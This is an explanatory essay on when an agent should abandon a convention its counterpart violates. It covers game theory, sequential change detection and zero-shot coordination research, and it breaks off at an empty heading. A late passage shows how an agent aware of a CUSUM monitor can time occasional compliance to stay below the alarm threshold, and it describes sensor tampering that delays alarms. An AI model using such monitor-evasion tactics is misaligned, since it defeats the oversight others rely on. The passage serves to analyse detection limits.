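# When an AI agent should stop following a convention that its counterpart is violating

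## Conventions, violations and why leaving a convention is risky

When two cars meet on a road narrowed to one lane by parked vehicles, one has to wait, and drivers mostly settle which one by convention. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, though another pattern could have worked as well. Ships, aircraft, mobile robots and software agents also rely on conventions about who gives way, who goes first and which way to turn. These conventions prevent collisions only while both parties follow them. A party that sees the other break a convention has to choose whether to keep following it alone or abandon it.

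Two agents, A and B, are approaching a narrow passage with one passing bay from opposite ends. The local convention is that B pulls into the bay and A drives through. A is now close enough to expect B to slow down, but B has not done so. B is A's counterpart, the party whose compliance is in question. If B carries on, that is a violation, which means behaviour that the convention rules out, whatever its cause. If A responds by breaking the convention too, that is a deviation. They will crash if A drives on and B never yields, but they may also crash in the bay if A heads for it and B then yields a moment late.

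An agent takes a risk if it keeps following a convention that its counterpart is violating. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) describes simulated ships that follow the traffic rules of the sea. About 3 to 4 percent of 2,000 test scenarios ended in a collision, and these collisions happened when the other vessel did not react as the rules require. The risk of leaving the convention is less obvious and comes from how conventions work.

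### Lewis's definition

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis treated conventions as solutions to coordination problems, situations in which each party's best action depends on what the others do, their interests mostly coincide, and more than one combination of actions would suit everybody. One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. To restore the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, though it could as well have been the person called, or the older of the two. Like a yielding rule, this convention gives the two parties different things to do.

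Lewis's fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population in some recurring situation. R is a convention if the following is true and is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow R.
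3. All have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each wants everybody to follow R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Each would want everybody to follow some rival regularity, incompatible with R, provided that at least all but one followed that.

Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions, so one driver who fails to yield does not abolish the convention. He also saw that a party's reason to conform is only as strong as its expectation that the other will conform. In one of his examples, a party gains 3 if both conform and loses 26 if it conforms alone. If it chooses the alternative, it gains 1 if the other party does too and nothing otherwise. It should then conform only if it is more than 90 percent confident that the other will. The threshold probability at which A should deviate is calculated in the same way from A's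 own stakes.

### Two games at the same passage

Suppose first that neither A nor B minds waiting, and both only want to get through without a muddle. This is a pure coordination game. Each cell of the matrix gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A goes** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no party gains by changing its own action alone. This game has two equilibria without randomizing: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. If the convention selects the one in which A goes, B has nothing to gain by breaking it. If both go, each gets 0 instead of 1. If A notices in time and yields, B gets the same 1 it would have got by waiting. A violation here is therefore almost certainly a mistake or a misunderstanding.

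Waiting usually costs something, though, and then the interests of A and B partly conflict. The standard model is Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Both want above all to avoid the crash, but each prefers the other to yield:

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes** | 1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

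The numbers are illustrative; the game is Chicken because of the order of the outcomes. The same two combinations are equilibria, but B now gets −1 when A goes and B yields, and 1 when B goes and A yields. By driving on when it should yield, B gains 2 if A gives way and loses 999 if A does not. The gamble is worth taking only if B is more than 99.8 percent sure that A will give way. Few people could be that sure of a human driver, who may be distracted, but they could be if A is a machine that always stops for anything in its path.

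This sort of violation is exploitation because B commits it deliberately and benefits by relying on A to keep following a rule, in this case to avoid collisions even when A has priority. That rule would be hard to do without. At sea, for example, Rule 17 of the collision regulations requires the ship with priority to manoeuvre if the other ship does too little, as *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) notes.

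A rule that settles Chicken is not quite a convention by Lewis's own test. It fails the fourth condition because B, having yielded, would be happier if A yielded too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the economist Robert Sugden's argument that such rules can still become established. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf use a broader notion of convention that in effect drops the fourth condition, so yielding rules count as conventions.

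Chicken is also an imperfect model of a road. In *Coordination*, Sugden (2005) describes two drivers approaching a crossroads, each of whom can slow down or maintain speed. If both slow down, they arrive without having settled who goes first, and he considers this worse for both than if only one had slowed. The matrix above leaves out this disadvantage. As in Chicken, though, each driver would rather be the one who maintains speed.

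Nothing in the payoffs of either game favours one of the two equilibria over the other. Two identical agents with no shared rule and no way to tell their roles apart can reach an equilibrium only by randomising. With the Chicken payoffs above, each would drive on in one meeting out of a thousand, so both would stop in nearly every meeting and they would crash in about one in a million. A shared rule selects one equilibrium by linking each agent's action to something both can observe, such as who arrived first or the colour of a signal. If A expects B to yield and B expects A to go, each does best by doing what the other expects, so the rule needs no enforcement as long as those expectations last.

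### How a deviation can cause the collision

Each of the two equilibria is safe only if both agents follow the same one. When A deviates, it switches to the equilibrium in which A yields and B goes. That works if B really is going. If B was only slow to yield, it is about to do so, and both agents yield at once. This outcome looks harmless in the Chicken matrix, but in a lane with a single passing bay it can mean that both cars steer into the same space. If A had stopped in the lane instead, the result would probably have been milder, with both cars stationary and a chance that they start again together.

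One mismatch can also lead to more. *Oscillations in two-person avoidance control* (Kish, 2016) models two people who meet on the same side of a hallway just wide enough for two. After each fixed reaction time, a walker switches sides if the average sideways distance between them over that time was too small. If their reaction times are equal, they keep switching together until they collide. Unequal reaction times end the switching sooner. With Kish's settings, if one walker's reaction time is at least a quarter shorter than the other's, the one who reacts more slowly never has to move. Extra room also helps. In a version with three tracks and a random choice of side, the chance that the two are still dodging halves with every round. Either walker can also break the cycle at any point by stopping or speaking.

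Kish's model is minimal by design and uses no data from real walkers, but the mechanism does not depend on hallways. Two parties that react to the same evidence in the same way and at the same speed keep cancelling each other's corrections. A convention makes them act differently, because one yields and the other does not. An agent that leaves the convention loses that difference when it is most useful.

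Two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side to avoid each other lose a few seconds. Johnson (2019) points out in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* that agents with inertia can crash, because they cannot stop or change direction at once. In his simulation, a driver holds the throttle open towards a stationary cyclist while a safety system repeatedly brakes, and without a further safeguard the car hits the cyclist. Only the car moves in this test, so it shows the effect of inertia but not the full two-sided problem.

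### Four explanations of an apparent violation

Whether a deviation would rescue A or endanger it depends on what B does next, and that depends on why B has not yielded.

B may have made an error or may be late to comply, perhaps because the driver has not seen A, has misjudged who arrived first, or is slow to brake. A should then signal and give B time to comply while there is still room to stop, because B will probably correct itself, and if A has already deviated, their actions could conflict.

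B may be unable to comply, as when its brakes have failed or a heavy ship cannot turn in time. A should then get out of B's way as early as it can, since signalling or waiting will not change what B does. Inability can be a matter of degree. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, the same rule-following model achieved 95 percent compliance with the traffic rules when steering a container ship and 85 percent when steering a tanker. Most of the shortfall came from the rule on giving way to crossing vessels. The container ship is more manoeuvrable, which probably explains much of the gap.

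B may be following a different convention and believe that it is complying. A should then look for a pattern that both recognise, or adopt B's, because if A keeps to its own convention, the two will conflict even though both are following rules in good faith. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a small experiment in which researchers trained one language model to yield to the right for emergency vehicles, as the American convention requires, and another to yield to the left, which they gave as the Indian convention. When the two models chose actions for the same road scenes, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations because each followed the convention it had learned. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

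A's idea of the convention can also go out of date. In one run in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), all 24 agents in a group followed an established convention in a naming game, where agents try to match each other's choice of name. Six committed agents, a quarter of the group's size, then pushed for a different name, which had completely replaced the old one after 162 interactions. This was a single run of a model that the researchers chose because it converges, so it illustrates how a convention can be replaced but doesn't establish how often that happens.

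Finally, B may be exploiting A. Giving way still avoids the crash, but it also rewards the violation, so A has to consider later encounters too. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist at a crossing where cyclists have priority only if they dismount and walk. The cyclist can tell an autonomous vehicle from one with a human driver. Stopping is the autonomous vehicle's best action whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist always rides across. When the driver is human, the model has a mixed equilibrium in which the cyclist usually yields. Michieli and Badia chose the payoffs themselves, so the model shows why exploitation could benefit a cyclist but doesn't estimate how many cyclists would try it.

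Exploitation also differs from the other explanations in that the exploiter has a different objective from its counterpart, whereas lateness and mismatched conventions can cause failures even between agents that want exactly the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes miscoordination, in which parties with the same objective fail to align their actions, from conflict, in which their objectives partly diverge and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one without hurting the other. According to the paper, more capable AI systems are expected to get better at avoiding miscoordination, but greater capability may make conflict worse.

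A therefore faces three questions. The first is whether B has abandoned the convention, which A has to judge from B's movements so far, using statistical tests if there is time. The second is why B has abandoned it. Speed and position are poor evidence of the reason, since a car with failed brakes looks much like a car with a bold driver from the front. The third is what to do, and A may have to decide this before it has answered the other two, because it may otherwise run out of room to stop. With two seconds left, failed brakes and a bold driver may well call for the same manoeuvre, and the difference between them matters only for what A does at the next meeting.

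## Detecting that a counterpart has stopped following the convention

Early evidence that B has abandoned the convention is ambiguous, because many drivers who are about to yield have not slowed down yet. If A concludes too quickly that B will not yield, it will sometimes raise a false alarm about a driver who was going to comply. If A waits for more evidence, false alarms become rarer, but the detection delay, the time from the start of a violation until A detects it, grows. Every detection method involves a tradeoff between false alarms and delay. The methods differ in what A must know about B beforehand and in what they guarantee.

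### Updating a probability

Suppose 5 percent of drivers in B's position ignore the convention, and A's sensor classifies B's movement once a second as "yielding" or "not yielding". The classification is "not yielding" 95 percent of the time if B has abandoned the convention and 60 percent of the time if B is complying, since compliant drivers often brake late. These figures are invented, but the method works the same way with measured ones.

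The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is if B has abandoned the convention than if B is following it. For a "not yielding" report it is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. By Bayes' rule, A should multiply its odds that B has abandoned the convention by the likelihood ratio of each report, as long as the reports are independent once B's intention is fixed. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

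| "Not yielding" reports in a row | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that B has abandoned the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 3 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 5 | 10.0 | 34% |
| 7 | 24.9 | 57% |
| 8 | 39.5 | 68% |
| 10 | 99.0 | 84% |

After five bad reports in a row, B is still more likely to be complying than not. Among 1,000 drivers, 50 ignore the convention, and about 39 of those would produce such a run. About 74 of the 950 who comply would also produce one.

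A single "yielding" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.4, or one eighth, so it cancels between four and five "not yielding" reports. A's estimate also depends on the starting probability. After eight "not yielding" reports, A should put the probability that its counterpart is ignoring the convention at 29 percent if only 1 percent of drivers ignore it, and at 91 percent if 20 percent do.

### Wald's test

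Bayes' rule gives A a probability at every moment but no rule for when to stop watching. It also needs a starting probability, which A may not have. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which doesn't need one. A multiplies the likelihood ratios of the reports as they arrive and keeps watching while the product stays between two thresholds. A concludes that B has abandoned the convention if the product reaches the upper threshold, and that B is complying if it falls to the lower one.

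An upper threshold of 1/α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, however long A watches (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). While B complies, the expected value of the product after the next report equals its present value. The product therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit, plays fair games and can't go into debt. By Ville's inequality, such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units, so a threshold of 20 limits the probability of a false alarm to 5 percent. In the same way, a lower threshold of β keeps the probability of clearing a driver who has abandoned the convention at or below β.

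The product reaches the threshold of 20 at the seventh report if every report is "not yielding", which happens 70 percent of the time when the driver has abandoned the convention. The average number of reports needed can be estimated with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Each "not yielding" report adds 0.46 and each "yielding" report subtracts 2.08, so if B has abandoned the convention, the sum rises on average by 0.95 × 0.46 − 0.05 × 2.08, or about 0.33, per report. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, and 3.0/0.33 gives an average of about nine reports. The true average is nearer ten, because the sum moves in jumps and usually ends somewhat above the threshold.

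This overshoot also makes the test more cautious than necessary. With a threshold of 20 and no lower threshold, the false-alarm probability in the example is about 4 percent, below the permitted 5 percent. Fischer and Ramdas remove some of this excess caution by enlarging each likelihood ratio as far as the 5 percent guarantee allows, while capping the product at the threshold. Their version of this one-sided test never stops later than the original.

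A false-alarm rate of 5 percent means that A accuses at most 5 percent of compliant drivers. The share of accusations that are correct also depends on how many drivers ignore the convention. If only 5 percent do, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 20 when the alarm sounds, the probability that the accused driver is ignoring the convention is just 51 percent, not 95 percent.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof requires independent observations and exact knowledge of how they are distributed under both hypotheses. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe two extensions. For a broad class of dependent observations, the test remains approximately optimal when the permitted error rates are very small. With more than two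 hypotheses, the observer can accept one once its likelihood ratio against each of the others has crossed a threshold, which is nearly optimal.

### A counterpart that complies first and changes later

Wald's test assumes that B's behaviour has not changed since A began watching. But B may start to slow down and then accelerate, or yield in a hundred meetings and not in the next. B's earlier compliance then delays detection, because the running sum of logarithms falls by about 0.56 per report while B complies. After ten compliant reports the sum averages −5.6. If A has set no lower threshold and is still watching when B stops complying, the sum takes about 26 further reports to reach 3.0, instead of the nine it would take from zero.

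The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this handicap by never letting the sum fall below zero. If ℓₙ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the nth report, the running total is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), starting from W₀ = 0,

and A raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The rule amounts to asking, after every report, whether there is some past moment from which the evidence for a violation has been strong enough. With b = 3.0, A detects a change of behaviour after about nine reports on average, even if W stood at zero when B changed.

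CUSUM offers a different kind of guarantee about false alarms. A procedure that runs indefinitely will eventually raise one, so A can control only the average time until that happens. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that a threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired average time guarantees at least that average. A threshold of 3.0 therefore guarantees an average of at least 20 reports before a false alarm. In the example the actual average is about 85, so a monitor that runs continuously would still flag a compliant driver about every minute and a half. Raising the guaranteed average to an hour, or 3,600 reports, takes a threshold of 8.2 and lengthens the detection delay to about 25 seconds.

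The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, and squaring that time doubles the delay. For rare false alarms the average delay is approximately

ln(average time between false alarms) / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average rise in the sum per report once B has changed, 0.33 in the example. It measures how easily A can tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade with noisy data whose average shifts at observation 500 by only a tenth of the usual scatter. The eye can't see the shift in a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 catches it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would be quicker to react, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

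Gary Lorden judged detection procedures by their longest average delay across all possible times of change and all possible histories before the change. He showed that CUSUM approaches optimality by this standard as false alarms become rarer, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts. The result again requires independent observations and known distributions.

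If A roughly knows how often drivers change their minds, it can again calculate the probability that B has abandoned the convention. Albert Shiryaev's method, from the early 1960s, adds a fixed chance of a change before each report and then applies Bayes' rule. If B is certainly complying at the start and has a 1 percent chance each second of abandoning the convention, eight "not yielding" reports in a row raise the probability that it has done so to 53 percent. Among procedures with the same probability of a false alarm, Shiryaev's has the shortest average delay in detecting a change.

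Average delay may be the wrong measure for a narrow passage, though. If A must brake within six seconds, detecting the violation after nine seconds is no better than detecting it after ninety. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) makes this objection to the standard criteria when an observer must detect a change within a fixed window. In the example, six reports can't raise the likelihood ratio above 15.8, so a threshold of 20 gives A no chance of an alarm in time. A seventh report would raise the chance to 70 percent. An agent with a deadline should therefore choose its threshold based on how many reports it expects before that deadline, and accept the resulting false alarms.

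### Betting against equilibrium

To use likelihood ratios, A must know how a violator behaves. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a test that doesn't require this knowledge, for games that the same players repeat many times. The test uses the game's payoffs to check whether the players are still in equilibrium.

One of their simulated games has two players with two actions each. These are player 1's payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

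| | Player 2 plays its first action | Player 2 plays its second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays its first action** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Player 1 plays its second action** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Player 2 chooses its first action in ten rounds out of eleven, so player 1 would do best by always choosing its own first action. Player 1 instead chooses its second action in one round out of five, which lowers its payoff by an average of 0.1 per round. This loss is the payoff gap, written η.

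1. After each round, the monitor computes a regret for every player and every action that the player could have taken. This number, X, is the payoff the player received minus the payoff the other action would have earned against the same moves by everybody else. If player 1 chose its second action and player 2 its first, then X for player 1's first action is 0.3 − 0.9, or −0.6. In equilibrium the average of X is never negative, because no switch of action would pay.
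2. The monitor bets that X will be negative. It stakes a fraction λ of an imaginary fortune, and the round multiplies that fortune by 1 − λX. With λ = 0.1, an X of −0.6 multiplies it by 1.06. When both players choose their second action, X is 0.5 and the fortune shrinks by 5 percent. When player 1 plays its first action, X is zero and nothing changes.
3. The fortune starts at 1 and accumulates over the rounds. In equilibrium every bet is fair or unfavourable, so Ville's inequality applies as it does to Wald's test. Statisticians call each round's multiplier an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.
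4. The monitor keeps a separate account for each player and action, and raises the alarm when any account reaches the total number of actions divided by α. Two players with two actions each make four accounts, so an error rate of 5 percent gives a threshold of 4/0.05, or 80.

The size of the bet matters. Small bets grow slowly, while large ones lose too much in unlucky rounds. Against the least favourable pattern of payoffs, the best λ equals the gap η, which the monitor usually doesn't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore spread the initial fortune evenly over all values of λ between 0 and 1 and let the successful bets dominate. For this version they prove that the account of a player with a gap of at least η reaches the threshold b after an average of at most

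12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)] / η²

rounds. With b = 80 and η = 0.1, the bracket comes to 8.48 and the bound to about 10,200 rounds. A monitor that knew the gap could choose its bet to suit, which lowers the bound to about 4,000.

Detection takes far fewer rounds in simulation than the general bound suggests. With a gap of 0.05, an error rate of 5 percent and a fixed bet of 0.1, the test needed about 911 rounds on average. The bound for that gap is about 44,000, though it applies to the spread-out bet, not the fixed one. The game above has a gap of 0.1, and the account's average growth at the same fixed bet implies about 450 rounds. Part of the difference arises because X is zero in most rounds of this game, so the account seldom loses money, whereas the bound has to cover games in which X swings between −1 and 1. The rest comes from slack in the proof. Even with those swings, a monitor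 that knew the gap and bet accordingly would need only about 900 rounds at a gap of 0.1. The bound is much too pessimistic as a forecast, but it is still useful as a guarantee and for how it scales, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the time.

Even the shorter times are too long for the test to work within a single encounter. A round here is a complete interaction with its own payoff, not one sensor report, so two delivery robots that meet at the same passing bay 50 times a day would need about 18 days to complete 911 rounds. The test also treats the rounds as independent draws from a fixed strategy and assumes that any deviation was already under way when monitoring began. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) relaxes the last assumption for tests of this kind by opening a new account at every round and summing the accounts, which lets the monitor detect a later change while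 limiting how often false alarms occur.

A more basic problem with using an equilibrium test to protect a convention is that the test doesn't show whether the players are in the equilibrium that the convention selects. Suppose that B always drives on at the passage, although it should yield, and A always gives way. B is exploiting A, but the pair are in an equilibrium of Chicken, so no account grows and the monitor raises no alarm, however long the exploitation lasts.

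The test also doesn't identify which player broke the convention. In a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors, Gauthier and colleagues had 15 players choose evenly among the three moves and five favour rock. The alarms came after about 2,000 rounds on average and mainly flagged the 15 players who chose evenly. This is correct by the logic of the test, since those players could have gained by switching to paper. But it would be a serious fault in a system that used the alarms to decide whom to stop trusting.

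### Checking a counterpart against a known policy

The second half of the same paper is closer to what A needs because it covers games in which the situation changes from moment to moment. It gives a test of whether an agent is following a specified policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. As in Wald's test, the monitor multiplies likelihood ratios, each of which is the probability of the observed action under a suspected alternative policy divided by its probability under the target policy. When n agents are observed, the alarm threshold is n/α. The average detection time is at most the sum of the logarithm of the threshold and an allowance for overshoot, divided by the average divergence between the two policies. The monitor does not use payoffs. If the target policy is the convention, the test will detect that B keeps driving on, even though A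 and B are in equilibrium.

A monitor that doesn't know how the agent deviates still needs an alternative to compare with the known policy, so it can average the likelihood ratios over a range of candidates. Gauthier and colleagues tried this on a simulated predator that was supposed to move at random but partly chased its prey. The monitor didn't know how strong the tendency to chase was, so it averaged over five possible strengths. Detection time still scaled with the inverse square of the true strength, as it would have if the monitor had known that strength. In one sample run with a strong tendency, the likelihood ratio passed the threshold of 20 after eight moves. A monitor can therefore detect a blatant departure from a known policy within a single encounter, and only subtle departures take hundreds of rounds to detect.

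An action that the target policy never allows would make the likelihood ratio infinite and trigger an alarm immediately. In a second experiment, a simplified football game, the researchers avoided this by giving every action at least a small probability under the target policy. Real monitors also need this precaution because a sensor can misread a legal action as a forbidden one.

### When the assumptions fail

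The reports in the passage example are unlikely to be independent. If B's driver looks at a phone for three seconds, all three reports in that time will be "not yielding" for the same reason. In the extreme case, five reports repeat a single piece of evidence, and the probability that B has abandoned the convention is 8 percent rather than 34. A faster sensor makes the error worse. At ten reports a second, A would reach the threshold of 20 in 0.7 seconds, but it would have learned little more than it could from one good look. Xie and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to compute the probability of each report given all the earlier ones. Under suitable conditions, CUSUM is then still approximately optimal when false alarms are kept rare, but A needs a model of how a driver's behaviour depends on what the driver did before.

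A wrong model of compliance can do even more damage. Suppose that compliant drivers at this passage brake later than A believes, so that 80 percent of their reports are "not yielding" instead of 60 percent. The chance that such a driver triggers an alarm within the first seven reports is 21 percent, four times the rate that the threshold of 20 was supposed to guarantee. If more than about 82 percent of a compliant driver's reports are "not yielding", the sum of logarithms drifts upwards even while B complies, and A will eventually raise an alarm about every driver unless it sets a lower threshold or stops watching. With more data, A becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion.

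A can protect itself by treating compliance as a range of behaviours and testing against the one most like a violation. If compliant drivers may produce anything between 60 and 80 percent "not yielding" reports, A should compute its likelihood ratios with 80. Each bad report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.19, and the average time to reach 20 rises from about nine reports to 32. Some delay of this kind is unavoidable. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that when false alarms must be rare, no procedure can have a shorter detection delay than the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the divergence between the actual violation and the compliant behaviour nearest to it. They also give a method that reaches this limit when the change is in the average of a bounded quantity. Detection therefore takes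 longer when a convention allows more latitude, because the nearest compliant behaviour is closer to the violation.

Rare violations are also hard to detect. If B ignores the convention in one meeting out of ten and A gets one report per meeting, the share of "not yielding" reports rises only from 60 to 63.5 percent. Detecting that rise at a threshold of 20 takes about 1,160 meetings on average, even if A knows exactly what change to look for. If B ignores the convention in one meeting out of twenty, detection takes about 4,700. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that an observer can eventually detect any fixed difference in average behaviour, but that the delay necessarily grows as the behaviour approaches the limit of what counts as compliance. Gauthier and colleagues account for this by having the monitor look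 only for gaps above a minimum size. They show that detection could otherwise take arbitrarily long.

These calculations assume that the counterpart ignores the test. A counterpart that knows about the test can break the rule often without being detected. Suppose A runs CUSUM with a threshold of 3.0 across many meetings, with one report from each, and B can control what the sensor detects. B drives on six times, raising the total to 2.76, then yields once, lowering it to 0.68. It can then drive on another five times without triggering an alarm. By keeping count, B can drive on in about four meetings out of five indefinitely. The monitor does limit how often B can break the rule, but only loosely at these settings. With a lower threshold, A would catch B sooner but would also accuse more drivers who are following the rule.

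A counterpart may also tamper with the evidence. Xie and colleagues review work on networks in which an attacker alters the readings of some sensors to delay an alarm or cause false ones. The defences raise an alarm only after several sensors have each crossed their own threshold, so the attacker can't trigger or suppress one through the compromised sensors alone. This gives A a reason to combine its own sensor readings with reports from other agents that can see B, provided that B doesn't influence them all.

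### Conventions that make violations visible

Better statistics can't help A detect a violation that looks the same to it as compliance. Whether violations look like compliance depends partly on the convention, and a designer can check this in advance. In *On Stable Multi-Agent Behavior in Face of Uncertainty*, Tennenholtz (2013, originally from 1997) studies two agents with a joint plan for reaching a shared goal, such as two warehouse robots that must each deliver an item. Each agent observes only its own state, which can include what it sees nearby. Tennenholtz calls the plan stable if it achieves the goal when both agents follow it, and if an agent that follows its own part will detect any deviation by the other that prevents the goal.

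Checking a given plan for this property is fairly easy. The algorithm searches for a sequence of events in which one agent sees exactly what the plan predicts at every step, while the other deviates and the goal is missed. If such a sequence exists, the plan lets the deviation go undetected. The search time grows only polynomially with the number of possible configurations of the system. Finding a stable plan is much harder. Tennenholtz proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it in polynomial time in general.

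The designer can avoid this difficulty by imposing a stricter requirement, that the plan be k-stable. In a k-stable plan, the other agent must detect every deviation within k + 1 steps, whether or not it threatens the goal. For a fixed k, a polynomial-time algorithm can find such a plan or establish that none exists. The algorithm only has to examine short stretches of the plan and join them together, whereas a plan that allows detection at any later time may depend on choices made far apart. A also needs fast detection at the passage, because learning of a violation after the crash would be useless.

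Tennenholtz's agents act in a world without noise, so a deviation either contradicts what the other agent should see or it doesn't. The same idea applies when observations are uncertain. Suppose the convention at the narrow passage also required B to slow to walking pace at a marked line well before the bay. Beyond that line, a compliant driver might produce "not yielding" reports only 20 percent of the time. Each report would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and two in a row would exceed the threshold of 20, which previously took seven reports.

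## Telling a mistake or a different convention from exploitation

When a sequential test raises an alarm, A knows that B has probably stopped following the convention, but not why. B may be late or mistaken, unable to comply, following a different convention, or exploiting A. Much of the evidence on clashing conventions comes from research on cooperative AI, where separately trained agents often fail to coordinate even though they have the same goal.

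### Private conventions from self-play

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. The copies share whatever convention emerges, so training never penalises an arbitrary one. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such conventions "handshakes". People and separately trained agents don't know them.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to play cards in ascending order in each of five colours, for at most 25 points, and the third misplayed card ends the game. A player can use a shared token to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Tokens are scarce, so good players rely on a convention to make hints convey more than their literal meaning.

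In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with what was then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". A partner like that could easily seem hostile, though both agents were trying to maximise the same score. Even consistently bad outcomes are therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

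### Avoiding arbitrary conventions or learning the local one

Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, trains agents not to rely on choices that a stranger could just as well make differently. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine, and a separately trained partner matches it one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is worth less, but it is the only one that both players can single out.

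If J is the expected score and π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²))

over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are permutations of the colours. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random permutation, so the agents can't attach a private meaning to, say, blue.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
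|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task, predicting whether a card is playable, also discourages private codes because it ties play to what the cards are. Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Games with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

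Other-Play only removes conventions that break a symmetry the designer has listed. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is just as arbitrary, but it isn't removed because swapping the colours doesn't change it. Cui and colleagues point out that finding all the symmetries of a game is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) therefore has the agents learn the equivalences, including some that go beyond relabelling.

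At the narrow passage there may be no equivalent of the 0.9 lever. If the only options are that northbound traffic goes first or that southbound traffic does, A has to find out which rule the locals follow. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give the agent a few observations of the group it will join. During self-play, the agent maximises

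expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the observed pairs of a situation s and an action a. The second term rewards policies that make the observed behaviour probable, and λ sets its weight.

In their traffic game, ten agents cross a grid to reach goals and pay a penalty for collisions. Twenty runs of plain self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Adding 20 observations, two for each agent, was enough to guide training to the group's convention. Imitating the same 20 observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver. Self-play could produce competent driving under either convention, so the observations were needed only to select the right one.

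The method also worked in a game where a speaker has 20 symbols for naming one of three landmarks, so at least 6,840 incompatible languages are possible. In a hunting game, agents trained by self-play alone never learned the profitable but risky convention of hunting together, while agents that had observed hunters often did.

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group is already in equilibrium. This assumption is why so few observations suffice, but it is a weakness if B is exploiting A. "B goes and A yields" is an equilibrium of Chicken, so an agent trained on observations of an exploiter could learn that giving way is the group's convention.

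### What recent agents achieve

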